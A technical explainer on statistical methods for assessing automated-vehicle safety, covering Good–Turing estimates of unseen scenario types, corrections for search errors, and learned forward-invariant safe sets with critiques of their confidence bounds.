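The coupon-collector method requires a guess about how rare the missing category is. The Good–Turing estimate does not, because it uses the number of categories that appear exactly once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If *f*₁ of the categories appear once in *n* scenarios, the estimated share of future scenarios that belong to unseen categories is

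*f*₁ / *n*.

If 12 categories appear only once in a collection of 4,000 scenarios, the estimated chance that the next scenario belongs to an unseen category is 12/4,000, or 0.3%. A vehicle that goes through 20 scenarios an hour would then meet an unseen category about once every 17 hours.

The formula follows from the chance of seeing a category exactly once. A category with frequency *p* can appear in any of *n* positions and must be absent from the other *n* − 1, so the probability is *n* *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all categories gives the expected value of *f*₁. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of

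*p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the chance that a category is absent from *n* − 1 scenarios and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the expected share of unseen categories after *n* − 1 scenarios. *Forking* (2026) also gives this identity. With thousands of scenarios, the difference between *n* − 1 and *n* is negligible.

A single estimate can be far off. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

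*f*₁/*n* + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / *n*).

In the example, the bound at 95% confidence is 8.3%, compared with an estimate of 0.3%. The bound is very cautious, and shrinking its margin above the estimate to 0.3 percentage points would take about 2.8 million scenarios.

Held-out drives give a tighter bound. The developer fixes the list of categories after the first 4,000 scenarios and then checks a new, independent sample against it. If 299 new scenarios all belong to known categories, the share of scenarios in unseen categories is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for failure rates. If 3,000 all do, the share is below 0.1%.

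A category with only one or two recorded examples may also have too few for testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to all categories seen fewer than a chosen number of times. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future scenarios in categories seen exactly once is 2*f*₂/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of categories seen twice. If *f*₂ is 9 in the example, this adds 0.45 percentage points, so about 0.75% of future scenarios belong to categories with at most one recorded example.

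The estimate of the unseen share assumes a random sample of driving. If a search selected the clips for danger, the estimate only describes further clips from the same search. Duplicates also make the estimate too low. If three cars record the same wrong-way driver, that category is counted three times instead of once and drops out of *f*₁. Counting events instead of clips avoids this.

Pooling scenario databases creates a similar difficulty. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European network that lets users search several databases as if they were one. This can fill empty cells in a table of tags, but the combined clips are not a random sample of any one ODD because the databases have different sources and purposes.

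### Correcting counts for the search's errors

A search returns some false clips and misses some real events. Precision is the share of returned clips that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that the search finds. The estimated true number is

clips returned × precision / recall.

If a search returns 50 clips from 10,000 hours of driving with a precision of 0.8, about 40 are correct matches. If its recall is 0.6, those 40 are 60% of the total, so about 67 events took place. The corrected rate is 6.7 per 1,000 hours, compared with 5 in the raw count. Recall is usually less certain than precision because measuring it requires checking the drives the search rejected. If that check only narrows recall to between 0.5 and 0.7, the total could be from about 57 to 80 events.

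When a model counts scenarios, its false positives can nearly offset the scenarios it misses. SCOUT, the model that Yildiz and colleagues trained to label traffic conflicts, had a precision between 0.79 and 0.89 and a recall between 0.72 and 0.85 across four groups of conflicts. Correcting its counts for both kinds of error would change them by at most 10%, even though about a fifth of its positive labels were wrong in three of the groups. The reference labels came from a largely automated annotator, and each figure averages over several kinds of conflict, so the correction for one rare kind could be much larger.

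Precision also varies by location. In the example, the search found 40 real events and 10 false ones. On roads where the event is ten times rarer but false alarms are just as common, it would find 4 real events and 10 false ones, so its precision would fall from 0.8 to 0.29. An engineer who still used 0.8 would estimate 19 events instead of 7.

The correction adjusts totals, but it can't determine whether a particular cell is empty. At a precision of 0.8, a cell with one clip has a 20% chance of containing no real example. Reviewers should therefore watch every clip in the cells with the fewest clips, and the clip for every category seen only once, before using the Good–Turing estimate. If 4 of the 12 categories seen once turn out to be tracking errors, the estimate falls to 0.2%. New kinds of event that the search has put in a common category are harder to find than tracking errors, because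 they don't appear among the categories seen once.

### What full coverage leaves open

None of the 18 tags in the highD table describes weather, light or the road surface, so the table's 100% figure would be the same even if every recording were made on a dry afternoon. The count also omits any road users missing from the data. De Gelder and colleagues call this a lack of completeness and distinguish it from a lack of coverage. They add that a vehicle in service can meet conditions outside its ODD, which no comparison with the ODD will reveal.

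A dataset that covers every tag, or even every pair of tags, can still miss larger combinations. Adding every feature to one tree soon produces more classes than anyone can record. Developers therefore have to decide which features can plausibly affect one another, such as rain and braking distance, and require every combination only for those.

A scenario collection can cover every condition and still contain them in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the numbers reversed and 90.7% with the proportions found in Germany. A collection with 100 clips in every cell has the same problem, because it gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones. To estimate performance on the road,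 the developer has to weight each cell's result by how often its conditions occur, using corrected counts. The developer still needs the separate results, because a serious weakness in a rare condition barely changes the weighted average.

A filled cell shows only that the collection includes that situation. The vehicle may have handled it badly, or a human may have been driving. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the number of tests with a safe result by the number of tests the ODD requires. If a vehicle takes one test for each of 180 cells and passes 171, scenario coverage is 100% but this ratio is 95%. In some scenarios no safe outcome is possible, such as when an obstacle appears too close to avoid, and the developer has to show this separately for each one.

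Such results apply to one version of the vehicle. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, because a recording may be a good test on one occasion and irrelevant on another. A cut-in that forces one vehicle to brake hard may be harmless for another that keeps a longer gap. They recommend searching in simulation for difficult cases within each scenario type and repeating the search for every new system.

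## Learning from driving data the set of states a vehicle stays within

A claim that a vehicle is safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD) covers far more traffic states than anyone can test. Weng and colleagues at Ohio State University therefore treat the ODD as a set of states and check whether this set contains no collisions and is forward invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. They first developed the method for simulation, where testers can choose the starting states, and then adapted it to recorded driving.

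### Traffic as a dynamic system

For testing, Weng and colleagues add an action u to the earlier equation for set invariance:

σ(t+1) = f(σ(t), u(t); ω(t)).

Here σ is the state of traffic, u is whatever the tester controls (such as how hard the lead vehicle brakes), and ω is all other disturbances. Friction can be part of u in a simulator and part of ω on a real road. The subject vehicle's decisions have no separate term because testers see only their effect on the next state.

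In car following, the state consists of the speeds of the two vehicles and the gap between them. Suppose a developer claims that the subject vehicle always keeps a gap of at least 1.5 seconds of travel at its own speed. Both vehicles are driving at 20 m/s, exactly 30 m apart, when the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² for one second.

- If the subject vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² during that second, it ends up at 17 m/s with a gap of 29 m. At that speed the claim requires 25.5 m, so the vehicle is still in the set.
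- If it doesn't react within the second, it is still doing 20 m/s and the gap is 27.5 m. It has left the set. It may still brake in time, but the claim is false.

Robust forward invariance allows the other vehicles to do anything within stated limits, and those limits determine whether a safe set exists. If the cars ahead and behind are both allowed to try to cause a crash, the vehicle in the middle has no safe state. Weng and colleagues therefore make the rear car brake at 3 m/s² or more at all times in their three-vehicle tests.

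They also set upper limits on gaps and speeds, because a gap of a kilometre doesn't need testing. Exceeding these limits doesn't count as leaving the set. In car following, a vehicle leaves the set only when the gap becomes too short.

The equation assumes that the present state contains everything that affects what happens next. Driving software often also uses data from the last few seconds, so the same three state values can lead to different decisions.

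### Sets that the vehicle almost never leaves

Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, define almost invariant sets formally, and Weng and colleagues adopt their definition. If g(σ) is the state that follows σ, a set Φ is ε-almost robustly forward invariant if

P({σ ∈ Φ : g(σ) ∉ Φ}) ≤ ε.

P is the probability when a tester draws σ at random from Φ. With 10,000 equally likely states and ε = 0.001, up to ten states may lead out of the set. The definition doesn't restrict which ten states these are, so they could all be fast approaches to a stationary queue. The value of ε also depends on how the tester draws the states. Wang and Jungers draw them uniformly, so a state that rarely occurs in traffic counts as much as a common one.

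Their own method looks for the largest invariant set within an allowed region. They start many runs at random points in the region and note when each one leaves, if it ever does. If the last run to leave does so at step 12, the states from which the system stays in the region for at least 12 steps form an almost invariant set, at a confidence level that depends on the number of runs. The method assumes a system without disturbances that eventually settles at a resting point, which traffic doesn't do. Weng and colleagues kept the definition and the sampling idea but needed other ways to search.

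### Checking a claimed set

Weng and colleagues use "validation" to mean checking a proposed set and "quantification" to mean searching for a safe one. Quantification is also useful when a proposed set has failed.

The simplest way to validate a set is to cover it with a grid and start one run from the centre of each cell. If each cell extends a distance δ from its centre in every direction, a set of volume |Φ| in *n* dimensions needs about

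|Φ| / (2δ)ⁿ

runs. For car following with speeds up to 30 m/s, gaps up to 100 m and δ = 1, this comes to 15 × 15 × 50, or 11,250 runs, which a simulator can manage. With six surrounding vehicles, the state has seven speeds and six gaps. The same grid then has about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ cells, and at a million runs a second they would take about 85,000 years.

Coarser cells reduce the number of runs but make the result less reliable, because the centre of a cell may be safe when one of its corners isn't. Using one run per cell also assumes that traffic responds the same way every time. If the lead vehicle may brake or accelerate, or the subject vehicle's reaction time varies between runs, one run per cell is not enough.

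Random sampling avoids the growth in the number of runs. The tester draws starting states independently, and the set passes if every run stays inside it. The number of runs required depends only on ε and the confidence level, by the same formula that gave 299 scenarios for a failure rate of 1%. For ε = 0.001 and 99% confidence, the tester needs 4,603 runs, whether the state has three dimensions or thirteen. But the same ε allows a larger unsafe region when the set is larger. Weng and colleagues combine the two approaches by drawing at random from the centres of the grid cells, which makes it easy for a program to check whether a new state lies inside the set.

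Two shortcuts reduce the number of runs needed. If the state can change only by a limited amount in one step, a vehicle can leave the set only from near its edge, so the tester can sample only there. The tester can also restrict the other vehicles to the actions that push the state furthest towards the edge. In car following, that means making the lead vehicle brake as hard as the limits allow. Choosing its accelerations at random took about five times as many samples to give the same result. In denser traffic, the worst action is much harder to identify.

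### Finding a safe set

Weng and colleagues compare several searches by what would happen if the number of runs grew without limit.

| Search | Procedure | Result with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated guessing | Choose a set at random, validate it and choose another if it fails | No guarantee |
| Pruning | Start with the whole grid and delete each cell from which a run leaves the remaining set | No guarantee |
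| Exploration | Start from one state and add every new state that the runs reach | Finds one safe set, if the starting state is in one |
| Pruning and exploration combined | Start with the whole grid, delete what leads to failure and add newly reached states | Finds the largest safe set, if the first grid is fine enough |

They argue against repeated guessing because each guess has the same chance of being right, however many came before. This is not conclusive, since independent guesses with any chance above zero would eventually hit a safe set. The search would still be very slow because failed guesses are not used to improve later ones.

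Pruning can delete safe states. Suppose a vehicle is safe at gaps above 27 m, and the grid has cells from 20 to 30 m and from 30 to 40 m. A run from the centre of the first cell, at 25 m, fails, so the program deletes the whole cell, including the safe strip between 27 and 30 m. In a run from 35 m, the gap then closes to 29 m before the vehicle recovers. This is safe, but 29 m is no longer in the set, so the program deletes the second cell too. The deletions can spread until little or nothing of the set is left.

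Exploration instead grows a set of states from a random starting state. When a run fails, the program discards the set and starts again from another random state. This method can't find every safe state if the safe states form separate groups, because no run from one group reaches another.

The combined search works as follows:

1. Cover the whole state space with cells.
2. Run traffic from a randomly chosen cell centre, and record which states lead to which.
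3. If the run fails, delete its starting state and every state linked to it in the record.
4. If the run reaches a state outside the current set, add that state, unless it lies too close to a deleted one.
5. When the set has stayed the same for enough runs in a row, make the cells smaller and repeat.

"Enough" is the number of runs that validation requires, about 2,300 for ε = 0.001 at 90% confidence. Every successful search therefore ends by validating the set it found. The guarantee holds only if each separate safe region contains at least one whole cell of the first grid, and nobody knows the size of those regions in advance. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so random sampling avoids exponential growth in validation but not in the search.

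### What the search found in simulation

Weng and colleagues first tried the combined search on two simple controllers. One brakes at 10 m/s² until it stops, whatever happens around it. The other uses the Intelligent Driving Model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car, with braking of up to 4.67 m/s². They measured the volume of each safe set, first with only a lead vehicle and then, over a smaller range of speeds and gaps, with a car behind as well:

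| Set of states | Always brakes | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle only | 26,734 | 19,793 |
| Three vehicles: states involving the one ahead | 1,149 | 1,055 |
| Three vehicles: states involving the one behind | 950 | 1,124 |

A car that always brakes rarely hits the one in front, so it has a larger safe set than one driven by the IDM controller when no car is behind it. In the three-vehicle case, which adds a car behind, the IDM controller has the slightly larger total, 2,178 against 2,099. Weng and colleagues therefore don't claim that a larger set means a safer vehicle.

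Two driving agents are easier to compare when one's safe set contains the other's. One experiment tested two agents that come with the CARLA simulator, one cautious and one aggressive, at speeds of up to 16 m/s. The search took 29 minutes of simulated driving for the cautious agent and 18 for the aggressive one. The cautious agent's safe set contained the aggressive agent's, so the cautious agent could handle every state that the aggressive one could.

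How aggressively other vehicles drive during testing affects the crash rate more than the safe set. Tests made up of emergencies produce a much higher crash rate than ordinary traffic. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) show in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that two ways of testing lead to the same safe set in the long run if both allow the same dangerous actions, even if they use them at different rates. The result does not hold if only one of them lets the lead vehicle brake hard.

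The researchers tested this on two simulated robots avoiding each other. Theory already specified a safe set for the robots' control rule, so the researchers could compare it with the sampled set. The two sets matched where the robots were moving apart. Where the robots were heading towards each other, they needed more distance than the theory predicted, because the theory assumed continuous control while the program acted only every 0.1 seconds. A more aggressive second robot tended to give a more accurate estimate. This experiment is the best evidence that the method can expose a faulty safety claim, because the researchers had an independent claim to check.

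The method also applies beyond road vehicles. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, used it to find the speeds, slopes and pushes that simulated two-legged robots can handle without falling. For one of the robots, this took about 619 runs on average.

### From recorded driving to a safe set

Nobody can restart a recording from a chosen state, and recorded states are dense in some regions and sparse in others. Grid cells large enough to cover the sparse regions would also include many states the vehicle never reached. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) therefore builds the set from the recorded states themselves.

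**Turning recordings into transitions.** A transition is a pair of consecutive states. In the earlier cut-in recording, the other car is in the subject vehicle's lane from 3 s to 6 s, which gives three transitions. In the first, the speeds stay at 30 and 25 m/s while the gap shrinks from 20 m to 15 m.

**Removing states that lead to failure.** The program links the states of all recordings without a collision into a network. It then removes every state in the network that is linked to a state from a recording with a collision. A recording that ends in a crash adds no states to the set, even from its uneventful first minutes, so the result depends on how the developer cuts the recordings into clips. The program links two recordings only where they contain identical states. Measured speeds and gaps rarely match exactly, so a crash in one recording removes few states from the others unless the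 developer rounds the values.

An α-shape encloses the remaining states. Each state is a point in a space with three axes, one for the gap and two for the speeds. The shape is defined by a ball of radius α that can move anywhere as long as no point is inside it. Wherever the ball touches three points at once, the triangle between them becomes part of the surface. A tiny ball passes between the points, leaving only the points themselves. An infinitely large ball gives the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Weng and colleagues search for the tightest shape that holds all the points in one piece, and check that it excludes the states from recordings with a crash.

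Requiring the set to be one piece can make it include states for which there is no data. Suppose the recordings contain queues below 5 m/s with gaps of 5 to 10 m, and motorway driving at 30 m/s with gaps of 40 to 80 m, but nothing in between. A single shape has to bridge the two groups, so it includes states at 15 m/s that nobody recorded. With the ball, one metre of gap also counts as the same distance as 1 m/s of speed unless the developer rescales the axes.

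**Counting transitions that stay inside.** The program replays all the transitions in random order and counts how many at the end of the sequence, in an unbroken run, start and finish inside the shape. If that number is *N* and the confidence level is 1 − β, then

ε ≤ 1 − β^(1/*N*).

The order of the transitions affects *N*, so the method averages ε over all possible orders. With 100,000 transitions that all stay inside, ε is 0.000069 at 99.9% confidence. If just one leaves, it usually interrupts the count partway through the sequence, and the average ε rises about tenfold, to 0.0007.

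Density is the number of safe states divided by the volume of the shape, and occupancy is the volume of the shape divided by the volume of the whole state space. Low density suggests that the shape consists mostly of gaps between recorded states. Because density is an average, it doesn't show where those gaps are.

The count has a serious weakness because the shape encloses every state from the collision-free recordings, so none of their transitions can leave it. If no recording contains a crash, ε depends only on the number of transitions, and would be the same for a careful and a reckless driver with equally many. To test whether the vehicle stays within the shape, a developer would have to build the shape from some drives and count exits in others.

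### Car following in three datasets

Weng and colleagues applied the metric to car following in three sources, always at 99.9% confidence:

- highD, the drone recordings of German motorways, with human drivers in cars and trucks
- SUMO, a traffic simulator, in which 20 vehicles with each of two controllers drove for 24 hours on urban roads and motorways
- 48 simulated emergency-braking tests from the European New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP), each run once with the same two controllers

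Both controllers use the Intelligent Driving Model with different settings. The close follower accepts a distance of 0.5 m and a headway of 0.1 s, and can brake at 9 m/s². The distant follower aims for at least 4 m and 4 s but can brake at only 2 m/s². The table gives the average time to collision (TTC), counting values above 9 s as 9 s.

| Data | Subject vehicle | Collisions | TTC (s) | ε (× 10⁻⁴) | Density | Occupancy |
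|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAP tests | Close follower | Yes | 1.37 | 13.0 | 0.83 | 19.6% |
| NCAP tests | Distant follower | Yes | 1.23 | 4.9 | 2.46 | 5.7% |
| SUMO | Close follower | No | 8.84 | 0.77 | 1.75 | 26.2% |
| SUMO | Distant follower | Yes | 8.58 | 0.51 | 2.01 | 32.7% |
| highD | Cars | No | 8.87 | 0.57 | 7.68 | 58.1% |
| highD | Trucks | No | 8.95 | 2.98 | 1.97 | 44.2% |

The ranking of the two controllers depends on the measure. In both sources, the distant follower is more dangerous by TTC but safer by ε and density. By occupancy, it is better in SUMO but much worse in the NCAP tests, where the lead vehicle behaves more aggressively and weak brakes leave few states from which the distant follower can avoid a crash. Weng and colleagues say one vehicle is safer than another only if ε, density and occupancy all agree.

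In SUMO, the distant follower does better on all three, even though it crashed there and the close follower did not. The method removes recordings with a crash before it draws the shape, so a crash has little effect beyond reducing the vehicle's data. A crash should still raise ε through the averaging, but this is not apparent in the published value.

In SUMO, the amount of data explains most of the difference in ε between the close and distant followers. The number of safe states is proportional to density multiplied by occupancy. By that measure, the distant follower had 1.4 times as many safe states as the close follower, and its ε is 1.5 times smaller. In the NCAP tests, the distant follower had slightly fewer safe states, so the difference in ε there must have another cause, perhaps the share of transitions that came from tests with a collision.

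The highD comparison is affected even more. Weng and colleagues conclude that truck drivers are mostly more dangerous than car drivers. The cars had 5.1 times as many safe states, and their ε was 5.2 times smaller. Neither group had a collision, so ε differs because the dataset contains more cars. More data also tends to enlarge the shape, which may explain some of the difference in occupancy. These results therefore don't show which group drives more safely.

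Weng and colleagues report that ε is mostly ten thousand times smaller than an upper bound on the fatality rate calculated from the distance driven without a crash, and they take this as a sign of greater precision. For highD cars, ε is 0.000057 and the bound is 0.0034, which is about 60 times larger. Both come from the same formula, but the bound is per mile and ε is per transition. The cars produced about 60 transitions a mile, so the gap comes from the difference in units rather than from greater precision.

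### Adding more vehicles and pedestrians

With vehicles on all sides, the state grows to 13 dimensions. The program divides the surroundings into six regions, one ahead and one behind in the vehicle's own lane and in each adjacent lane. For each region, it records the gap to the nearest vehicle and that vehicle's speed. If a region is empty, the program fills in harmless values, such as a gap equal to the maximum distance.

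On highD, the shape for cars filled 35% of this space and the shape for trucks filled 4.4%. At 22 to 23 m/s, trucks followed the vehicle ahead about as closely as cars did, and other drivers kept no more distance behind trucks than behind cars. The published ε for cars, 0.0004 × 10⁻⁴, can't be right, because it would require about 170 million transitions in 537 km of driving, or one every three millimetres. Without the factor of 10⁻⁴, it would require a transition about every 31 m, which is plausible.

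Adding the positions of the nearest pedestrians to the vehicle's two front corners makes 17 dimensions. Weng and colleagues used this space to examine Waymo's self-driving cars, from the company's public motion dataset, and the CARLA autopilot, which they ran in four simulated towns:

| Subject vehicle | Distance (km) | ε (× 10⁻⁴) | Density (× 10⁻²⁴) | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 41 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 0.96% |
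| CARLA autopilot | 399 | 0.81 | 18.4 | 1.18% |

CARLA's autopilot does better on all three measures, but it also drove almost ten times as far. The recorded gaps suggest a different ranking, because Waymo's cars kept longer gaps at 1 to 4 m/s and the autopilot came close to pedestrians over a wide range of speeds. Weng and colleagues say such comparisons are not necessarily fair, because the two drove in different surroundings. At these densities, the shapes also come almost entirely from interpolating between a few recorded states.

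The statistics require independent samples from the traffic in which the vehicle will drive. The researchers consider this generally true of their CARLA and SUMO data, but they don't know how the publishers of highD and the Waymo dataset selected and processed the recordings. The results from those two datasets therefore don't necessarily represent how safely the recorded vehicles drive. Nor can ε from the 48 NCAP tests be treated as a rate for ordinary roads, because experts chose those tests to be difficult.

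## Working out what a learned safe set guarantees

A learned safe set comes with a statement such as "with 99% confidence, the chance of leaving the set at the next step is at most 0.001". This bound assumes that the developer fixed the set before checking it on independent transitions from the traffic in question. Recorded driving rarely meets these conditions. Even when it does, the bound covers only one step, which may last a tenth of a second.

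### Deriving the bound

Let p be the true chance that a transition leaves the set. The chance that N independent transitions all stay inside is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. A developer who accepts a risk β of being misled by a lucky sample therefore needs (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For 99% confidence (β = 0.01) and ε = 0.001, this gives the earlier figure of 4,603 transitions. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number only to 6,905. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, because N grows almost exactly in proportion to 1/ε.

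The developer has to choose N before looking at the data, because anyone who keeps driving until 4,603 transitions in a row stay inside the set will eventually get such a run, even with a vehicle that leaves the set often. A plan that allows one exit needs 6,636 transitions for the same claim.

Counting failure-free miles uses the same formula, with miles in place of transitions. Weng and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives one mile through rush-hour Manhattan without a collision. At 90% confidence, this shows only that the fatality rate is below 0.9 per mile, or 90 million per 100 million miles. They object that the same mile on empty streets at 3 a.m. would give the same figure. A learned set improves on this by defining where the claim applies, but easy and difficult driving inside the set still count equally.

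Stating the result per step instead of per mile changes only the units, as in the earlier comparison for cars on German motorways. A safe set helps mainly because a vehicle can leave it without crashing. Exits are more common than collisions, so a test can reveal a weakness much sooner. It takes about 300 million failure-free miles to show by mileage alone, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle has fewer than one failure per 100 million miles.

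### Risk per step and risk per minute

At ten steps a second, a minute contains 600 steps. The chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so with ε = 0.001 the chance of leaving the set within a minute could be as high as 0.6. Over an hour the sum is 36, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the risk down to 0.001 per minute, ε has to be 0.001/600, which takes about 2.8 million independent transitions to establish at 99% confidence.

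The union bound also requires ε to hold at each of the 600 steps, but ε is an average over the states the tester drew. Suppose the tester draws uniformly from a set of 1,000 states and only one of them leads out of the set, so ε is 0.001. If ordinary driving takes the vehicle to that state within two seconds from anywhere in the set, every drive soon leaves the set. Recordings of ordinary traffic are less prone to this error than uniformly drawn states, because they contain each state about as often as the vehicle visits it.

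A tester can avoid the problem by treating each minute of driving as one sample and checking whether the vehicle stays inside the set throughout. If 4,603 independent one-minute runs all pass, the probability of leaving the set during a one-minute run is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence. That takes about 77 hours of driving, or 2.8 million steps of a tenth of a second. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent.

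Weng and colleagues note that the length of a run doesn't affect their theorem, which only needs independent starting states. They leave open whether longer runs have a theoretical benefit. Longer runs do have one if we count whole runs, because the resulting claim covers the full length of the run.

### Successive frames are not independent

Suppose a fleet records 50 drives with 2,000 transitions each, and none of the 100,000 transitions leaves the set. If the transitions were independent, ε would be 0.00005 at 99% confidence. If the transitions within each drive repeat one another, there are only 50 independent observations, and ε is 0.09 at the same confidence.

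The right value lies somewhere between these two. Where it lies depends on whether exits are spread over many drives or concentrated in a few bad ones, and a dataset without exits can't show which. The cautious choice is to count drives, or to pick one transition at random from each of 4,603 drives. Even separate drives can be dependent if they took place in the same storm or at the same roadworks.

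Recording the same drives at 100 frames a second instead of ten yields ten times as many transitions, so the formula gives an ε ten times smaller even though the vehicle hasn't driven any further. The risk per minute stays the same, so that is the figure to report.

Weng and colleagues replay the transitions in random order, but shuffling doesn't make dependent transitions independent.

### Checking a set on the data that built it

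Reusing data is sometimes harmless. Suppose a developer records the smallest gap in each of 99 drives and defines the safe set as every gap at least as large as the smallest of these. All 99 drives stay within the safe set by construction, but the next drive may not. If the drives are independent and take place in the same traffic, their smallest gaps are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next drive therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of having the smallest gap of all 100 drives and falling outside the safe set.

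The same argument works for maximum values. A new value exceeds the largest of N exchangeable ones with a chance of at most 1/(N + 1), and ties only reduce it. With 99 drives, the chance is at most 1%, averaged over all the limits that different sets of 99 drives might have produced. To be 95% confident about the one limit obtained, the developer has to use the earlier formula, which gives 3%.

A single recorded value determines this set. An α-shape, by contrast, can follow every recorded point, and then reusing the data is no longer harmless. If α is close to zero, all the recorded transitions stay inside the set, but almost every new one would leave it.

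Weng and colleagues average ε over all replay orders, but this doesn't remove the circularity. If all the transitions stay inside the set, every order gives the same ε. If some leave, averaging gives a needlessly weak bound. In the earlier case of one exit in 100,000 transitions, averaging gives 0.0007, while an ordinary binomial calculation gives 0.00009.

The algorithm as printed also assigns the wrong weights to the possible values of N. With 100,000 transitions, it returns about 0.00008 if none leaves the set and about 0.00001 if ten do, so exits wrongly improve the score.

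Held-out drives avoid the circularity of testing a learned safe set on the data used to choose it. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn a candidate set from one collection of transitions and certify it with another. Because the second collection played no part in choosing the candidate, it can be used to test the candidate like any set fixed in advance. They require two independent data collections and don't accept splitting one stored collection afterwards. For a test fleet, the nearest equivalent is a separate group of drives.

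The method's stronger claim covers a chosen number of steps and holds for every state in the set, not just on average. The program works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the chance of staying inside the set for the remaining steps and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then keeps the value of the best action for each state. A state passes if its value at the first step is at least 1 − ε.

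This requires knowing a list of features of the present state and action whose weighted sum gives the probability of each next state. Nobody has such a list for traffic. The result also shows only that some sequence of actions would keep the system inside the safe set, and the vehicle's own software may choose a different one.

If a set fails and the developer enlarges the training data and tries again, the new candidate has another chance to pass by luck, which lowers the overall confidence. With ten attempts at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 40%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the ten attempts. For ε = 0.001, each attempt then needs 5,296 fresh transitions instead of 2,995.

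### Mined clips

The bound applies to transitions drawn in the same way as the sample, but a scenario search is designed to sample transitions in different proportions from those on the road. Suppose cut-ins account for 2% of transitions on the road but half of a mined sample of 2,000. In the sample, 20 of the 1,000 cut-in transitions and one of the 1,000 others leave the set, so the pooled exit rate is 1.05%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of transitions on the road gives 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%.

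Selection can also make a vehicle look safer than it is. If a dataset's publisher discards clips with broken tracks, and tracks break most often in dense traffic, the remaining clips are too easy.

Reweighting requires the true share of each group, which the developer has to estimate from counts corrected for search errors. It also assumes that the clips in each group are a random sample of that group, which isn't true if the search returns only the closest cut-ins. Reweighting can't represent a kind of traffic with no clips, so the developer has to add the full estimated share of unseen categories to the bound.

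When no recorded transition leaves the safe set, the developer can bound the probability of leaving for each group separately and then combine the bounds. Suppose none of 5,000 independent cut-in transitions and none of 3,000 others leaves the set. The upper bounds are then 0.0007 for cut-ins and 0.0012 for the rest, each at 97.5% confidence. If cut-ins make up 2% of transitions on the road, the combined bound is 0.0012 at 95% confidence. More cut-ins would barely change that figure, because nearly all of it comes from ordinary driving. Mined clips are therefore more useful for building the set and for supporting a separate claim about cut-ins, while a random sample of drives is better for the overall bound.

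### New software and new traffic

A new software release changes which state follows which, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero. A developer can keep some of the old evidence by feeding the recorded inputs to the new release and comparing its commands with the old release's. Where the commands are the same, the next state is as likely to be inside the set as before. If the commands differ in a share δ of transitions, the chance of leaving the set is at most ε + δ, where ε is the bound for the old release.

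With ε = 0.001 and commands that differ in 2% of transitions, the bound is 0.021, so the developer still has to test the changed cases separately. The comparison also covers only one step from states that the old release visited. The new release may steer the vehicle into states that the old one avoided, which would need new recordings.

Transitions that a fleet collected before a city lowered its speed limits describe the old traffic. When traffic changes like this, the developer has to sample the new traffic or show that the change can't affect the claim.

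### What a limit on the dynamics adds

Stronger assumptions about how the vehicle and traffic behave can replace some of the data. *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the system is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, which means that two states a distance r apart lead to next states no more than L × r apart. One recorded transition then limits where all nearby states can go next. If a recorded gap of 30 m becomes 29.5 m and L is 1.2, every gap within half a metre of 30 m must end up between 28.9 and 30.1 m.

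The program starts with all allowed states as the candidate set and divides them into cubes. It then works as follows:

1. For each cube, find the nearest recorded state and draw a larger cube around it that covers the first one.
2. Use L to calculate a region that must contain every next state from the larger cube.
3. Keep the original cube if this region lies entirely inside the candidate set, and delete it if the region lies entirely outside.
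4. If the region lies partly inside, split the cube. Once the cubes are too small to split, leave it out.
5. Repeat until the set stops changing.

A vehicle that starts anywhere in the remaining set then never leaves it. The guarantee is not probabilistic, and it holds whether or not the recordings are independent, mined or already used to build the set. Poor data make the set smaller but don't make the guarantee false, and with too little data the set is empty.

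Strong and colleagues tested the program on systems with two variables. In a nonlinear system whose allowed states cover an area of 4, the largest set from 10,000 random samples had an area of 3.286. An earlier version of the program, which could choose where to sample, reached 3.467 with 2,178 samples. In n dimensions, each split produces 2ⁿ smaller cubes, or 8 for car following and 8,192 for the 13-dimensional state with vehicles on all sides.

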